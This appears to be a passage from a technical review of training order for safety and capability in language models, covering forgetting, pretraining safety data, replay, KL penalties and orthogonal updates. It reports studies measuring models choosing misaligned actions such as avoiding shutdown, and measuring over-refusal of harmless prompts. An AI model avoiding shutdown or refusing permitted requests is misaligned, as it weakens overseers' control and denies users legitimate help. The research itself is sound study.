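Li and Hiratani derive two rules for ordering tasks. The first is that the least typical task should come first and the most typical last, where a typical task is one that resembles the others. The second is that neighbouring tasks should be dissimilar. Here X is the least typical task and Z the most typical, so the first rule gives the order X, Y, Z. The second rule puts X between Y and Z, because they are the most similar pair. The best order, Y, X, Z, follows the second rule and still ends with the most typical task. One possible explanation is that training on Z at the end restores much of what training on X overwrote in Y.

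The first rule works best when the tasks are strongly similar on average, and the second needs enough tasks. Li and Hiratani tested both rules on three standard image classification datasets, estimating similarity from how well a network trained on one task performed on another. Both rules improved average performance in two types of network. Li and Hiratani have not tested the rules on language models or on goals such as harmlessness, and the rules require data from every task in advance.

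The theory is less useful for two goals. A is as similar to B as B is to A, so the formula gives the same total error whichever is trained first. With an input similarity of 0.5 and unrelated outputs, the total is 0.31 in either order, and all of it falls on the task trained first. The theory therefore cannot produce a one-directional tradeoff between two goals.

Li and Hiratani add up the errors on all tasks with equal weight, but under a safety requirement, errors on safety count more. If an error on safety counts ten times as much as one on helpfulness, the weighted total in this example is 3.1 when safety is trained first and 0.31 when it is trained last. Training safety last is then better under their theory, but only because of the weights.

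### Safety before or after task training

The most direct comparison of both orders in a language model comes from Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B on one of three safety tasks and one of three capability tasks, in both orders, with three random seeds. The capability tasks were science and common-sense questions. The safety tasks were recognising toxic statements, answering questions without relying on stereotypes, and responding well after someone points out an unsafe remark. The averages of their results over the nine pairs are:

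| Order | Safety accuracy | Capability accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, then safety | 95.5% | 65.7% |
| Safety, then capability | 77.6% | 69.2% |

Training safety last instead of first raised safety by about 18 points and lowered capability by 3.5 points. In all nine pairs, the safety task lost more when it was trained first than the capability task did when it was trained first. The average losses were 17.9 points for safety and 3.8 points for capability.

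The size of the gap depends heavily on the tasks. The stereotype task lost 43 to 47 points when either of two multiple-choice tasks followed it, while the dialogue task never lost more than 4.4. Raw points also exaggerate the asymmetry in one of the worst cases. Training on toxicity after yes-or-no common-sense questions lowered the common-sense score from 61% to 52%, and training in the opposite order lowered toxicity accuracy from 91% to 53%. If guessing gives 50% on both tasks, these drops erased about 84% and 92% of the original score above chance.

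These safety tasks also differ from harmlessness in a chat model because none of them tests whether the model refuses a harmful request. The study is good evidence that order can matter a great deal in language models, but weaker evidence that refusal training in particular should come last.

Ung and colleagues also tested whether curvature predicts forgetting. After training on each task, they estimated the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian, which measures the sharpest curvature of the loss. Two of the three safety tasks had much sharper curvature than the capability tasks, and tasks with sharper curvature were forgotten more during later training (R² = 0.85). This result, though based on only six tasks, supports a prediction of the curvature explanation that Kwapong's image experiments did not test. It also suggests training the task with the sharpest loss last. Sweeney's Lie bracket method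 uses more information but is reliable only over short runs.

The order may matter less if developers briefly retrain the model on the first goal afterward. When Ung and colleagues trained on safety, then capability, then 5% of the original safety data, safety returned almost to its earlier level with only a small loss on the capability task. Developers would still need to check safety for individual groups as well as on average. After capability training, the model's accuracy on toxic statements fell most for statements about Muslims, and in one run the worst-affected group lost 10 points more than the average.

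On some data, the order barely matters. In the UltraFeedback experiments of Bhandari and colleagues, reversing the order changed the final margins for honesty and instruction following by less than 0.7, when all of those margins were above 13. Results differed so much between their datasets that the names of the goals alone are not enough to choose an order.

### Safety data in pretraining

Developers can also introduce safety before any fine-tuning begins. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and added synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1% of the training text. They asked the models to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in invented situations, such as one in which the model could avoid being shut down. The added documents reduced misaligned choices from 45% to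 9%. On questions from sources the documents did not cover, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

Much of the benefit survived fine-tuning. After both models received the same supervised training and DPO, and were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the added documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Its average score on seven capability tests fell by at most 4 points. This is good evidence that the effects of early training can persist, but the test measures choices in imagined situations, not responses to harmful requests.

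The effects of early training don't always persist, however. Training another model on documents about AI systems behaving badly raised its rate of misaligned choices to 51%, but after fine-tuning it made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to the bad behaviour may have made it easier for later training to remove.

Adding the documents only during midtraining, the final tenth or so of training before fine-tuning, gave most of the improvement. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) defines alignment midtraining as training on ordinary-looking documents that contain facts, rules or motivations meant to influence a model's later behaviour. Developers can apply it to an existing base model, which takes far less compute than repeating pretraining.

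In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and introduced safety data after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, or never. Until then, each model saw only text that a filter had judged safe. The safety data included refusals of harmful requests and harmful passages rewritten to explain the danger. Some versions also placed a special marker inside harmful text.

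With ordinary sampling, the models that began receiving safety data 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining were the safest, both immediately after pretraining and after instruction tuning. After further fine-tuning on school maths, the model that began at 20% was the safest. The base model that had seen only safe text was the least safe, so removing harmful material altogether was worse than teaching the model about it in context.

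The best timing changed when models generated answers with SafeBeam, which drafts several continuations at once and drops those likely to lead to the harmful-text marker. With this method, models were safest when training included the safety data from the beginning, probably because they had more time to learn what the marker meant.

Introducing safety data earlier in training did not noticeably reduce capability. Average accuracy on seven tests was 37.2% for the model that received safety data from the start and 36.1% for the one that never did. With ordinary sampling, introducing the data earlier also slightly increased the share of harmless requests that the models answered.

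A model that starts safety training earlier also sees more safety data, so timing and amount change together. Sam and colleagues reply that safety did not rise steadily with the amount. But the same pattern would appear if there were a best amount of safety data rather than a best starting time. Separating timing from amount would require models that receive equal amounts of safety data at different stages.

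### Replay and output matching

When developers train for safety early, they can protect it during later stages. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) compared two ways of doing this in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. The models learned to write code, summarise German news and answer science questions, one task after another. For each task, the researchers mixed 500 stored examples into 5,000 task examples. The stored examples were 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless but suspicious-sounding requests with helpful answers.

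They used the loss

L = L_task + β L_replay + α L_match

L_replay is the ordinary training loss on the stored answers. L_match is the squared difference between the raw next-token scores of the current and original models on the same examples. Replay sets β to 1 and α to 0, output matching sets β to 0 and α to 1, and the combined method sets both to 1. The table shows average results over three task orders. Over-refusal is measured on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts chosen to sound dangerous.

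| Training | Mistral, harmful answers | Mistral, over-refusal | Llama, harmful answers | Llama, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| No protection | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Replay | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Output matching | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

On Mistral, replay cut harmful answers by 51.1 points from the original level but raised over-refusal by 53.4 points. Output matching cut harmful answers by 5.4 points and raised over-refusal by 5.1. Replay teaches the model new refusals, whereas output matching mostly preserves the behaviour it already had. Output matching is therefore a good choice when the original model is acceptable, but not for a model like Mistral, which originally answered half of all harmful requests.

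Scores on the three tasks were similar with and without protection, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the over-refusal. Developers can partly control over-refusal by changing the mix of stored examples. In two task orders on Mistral, using equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples lowered over-refusal by 11 and 15 points and raised harmful answers by 5.5 and 1.2 points.

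Protection also made the order of the later tasks far less important. Without it, the final rate of harmful answers across the six task orders ranged from 57.9% to 76.2% on Mistral and from 19.6% to 52.1% on Llama. The highest rates came from orders that ended with science questions. With the combined method, the rate ranged from 6.2% to 8.8% on Mistral and from 0.8% to 2.1% on Llama. For this kind of fine-tuning, a developer would gain much more from adding protection than from finding the best task order.

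### KL penalties and orthogonal updates

A KL penalty resembles output matching but compares probabilities instead of raw scores. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. Developers compute it between the output probabilities of the current and original models on a small set of examples of good behaviour, then add a multiple of it to the training loss.

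In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared this KL penalty with six other methods. In one experiment, they tried to train Qwen3-8B to give bad medical advice without becoming misaligned on other topics, using about 300 examples of good behaviour. Mixing these examples into the training data did not preserve general alignment. Giving them more weight did, but the model learned the medical task less well. The KL penalty and a version of DPO gave the best combinations of task performance and alignment, although a tradeoff remained.

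In the second experiment, Gemma-2b learned to find greatest common divisors from conversations in which the user's proposed answer was always correct. The model improved at maths but also became more likely to confirm wrong answers. Gradient projection, which removes the part of each task step that lies along the gradient for good behaviour, gave the best result. The KL penalty was also promising, but the error ranges were wide even with six random seeds. The evidence favours a KL penalty as a simple first choice, though it does not always work best.

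Orthogonal updates apply a similar idea to the weights. In *OrthAlign*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) train for harmlessness first, then decompose the resulting weight change into directions ranked by size. They assume that the largest directions carry most of the harmlessness training, so they restrict helpfulness training to the smaller ones. To decide how many of these to use, they scale them up and check how much of the model's reward on safety examples remains. By default, they require at least two-thirds to remain.

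Their theory supports the idea less directly than they suggest. It concerns directions in which the safety score curves sharply, while the method uses directions in which the weights moved furthest, and these may differ. The theorem also limits how much the safety score can rise, but the concern is how far it might fall. Applying the same algebra to a safety loss would limit the fall, provided the second-order approximation holds.

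The experiments compared OrthAlign with ordinary DPO, using each to train for harmlessness and then for helpfulness. Harmlessness is the share of harmful requests that received a safe answer, and helpfulness is the win rate against a reference model.

| Model and helpfulness data | Harmlessness, DPO → OrthAlign | Helpfulness, DPO → OrthAlign |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, UltraFeedback | 66.5% → 88.1% | 72.3% → 69.9% |
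| Llama-3, HelpSteer2 | 71.2% → 93.8% | 59.2% → 65.7% |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 51.0% → 80.6% | 74.2% → 72.2% |
| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | 45.1% → 90.3% | 69.1% → 63.1% |

Harmlessness improved greatly in every case, but helpfulness fell in three of the four, so the method reduces the conflict without removing it. Lin and colleagues did not report over-refusal, which was the main drawback of replay, so some of the safety gain might come from the model refusing more requests of every kind. Keeping updates orthogonal also does not always work, since another orthogonal method, O-LoRA, performed poorly in Azarbal and colleagues' experiments.

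With protection of this kind, reversing the order changed the average of the two scores only slightly. OrthAlign's average was 77.3% with harmlessness trained first and 79.6% with helpfulness first. The method in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* did better with harmlessness first, averaging 86.3% compared with 82.1% for helpfulness first. These averages can't show whether either order meets a safety requirement, because an average can hide a large loss on one goal.

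### A worked choice for two goals

Since no order is best for every model and dataset, a developer has to test both orders for their pair of goals. This takes four training runs from the same starting model: one for each goal alone and one for each order. The runs should use the same data and settings, and each should be repeated with several random seeds. In the invented table below, goal A is safety, goal B is helpfulness, and the last two rows show the results of the two sequential runs.

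| Training | Safety | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Safety only | 80 | 45 | 62.5 |
| Helpfulness only | 59 | 80 | 69.5 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 75 | 78 | 76.5 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 81 | 50 | 65.5 |

Safety training lowered helpfulness by 15, while helpfulness training lowered safety by only 1. This suggests training safety first, so that helpfulness training can repair the damage. The sequential runs confirm this when the two goals are weighted equally, with an average score of 76.5 for safety first and 65.5 for helpfulness first. In Plaut's experiment, the developer would not need to weight the goals, because training safety first gave slightly better average scores on both.

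Now suppose the model must score at least 78 for safety. The model trained for safety first no longer qualifies. Of the two that do, the one trained for helpfulness and then safety is the better choice, because it scores 50 for helpfulness and the other scores 45. The same measurements therefore support opposite orders, depending on how the developer values safety.

Meeting the requirement this way lowers helpfulness by 28 points to gain 6 points of safety, so the developer should try protecting safety before accepting that loss. Suppose that adding replay to the second stage of the safety-first run gives 79 for safety and 72 for helpfulness. This model would be the better choice if its scores were exact. But if the safety score is the percentage of 500 test prompts handled safely, its standard error is about 1.8 points, and the true score could easily be below the required 78. To be 95%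 confident of meeting the requirement, the developer would need a score of about 81, or about ten times as many prompts to be equally confident with a score of 79.

In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results for Llama, the two ways of choosing lead to different methods. If harmful answers and over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard count equally, fine-tuning without protection is best. Its two failure rates total 49.4 points, compared with 73.7 for the next best method. But that model answers 38.3% of harmful requests. If the developer allows at most 10%, three methods qualify, and the combined method is best because it over-refuses least. The choice also changes if over-refusal is measured on XSTest. Output matching alone would then be best, because it refuses 4.5% of harmless prompts, compared with 10.5% for the combined method.
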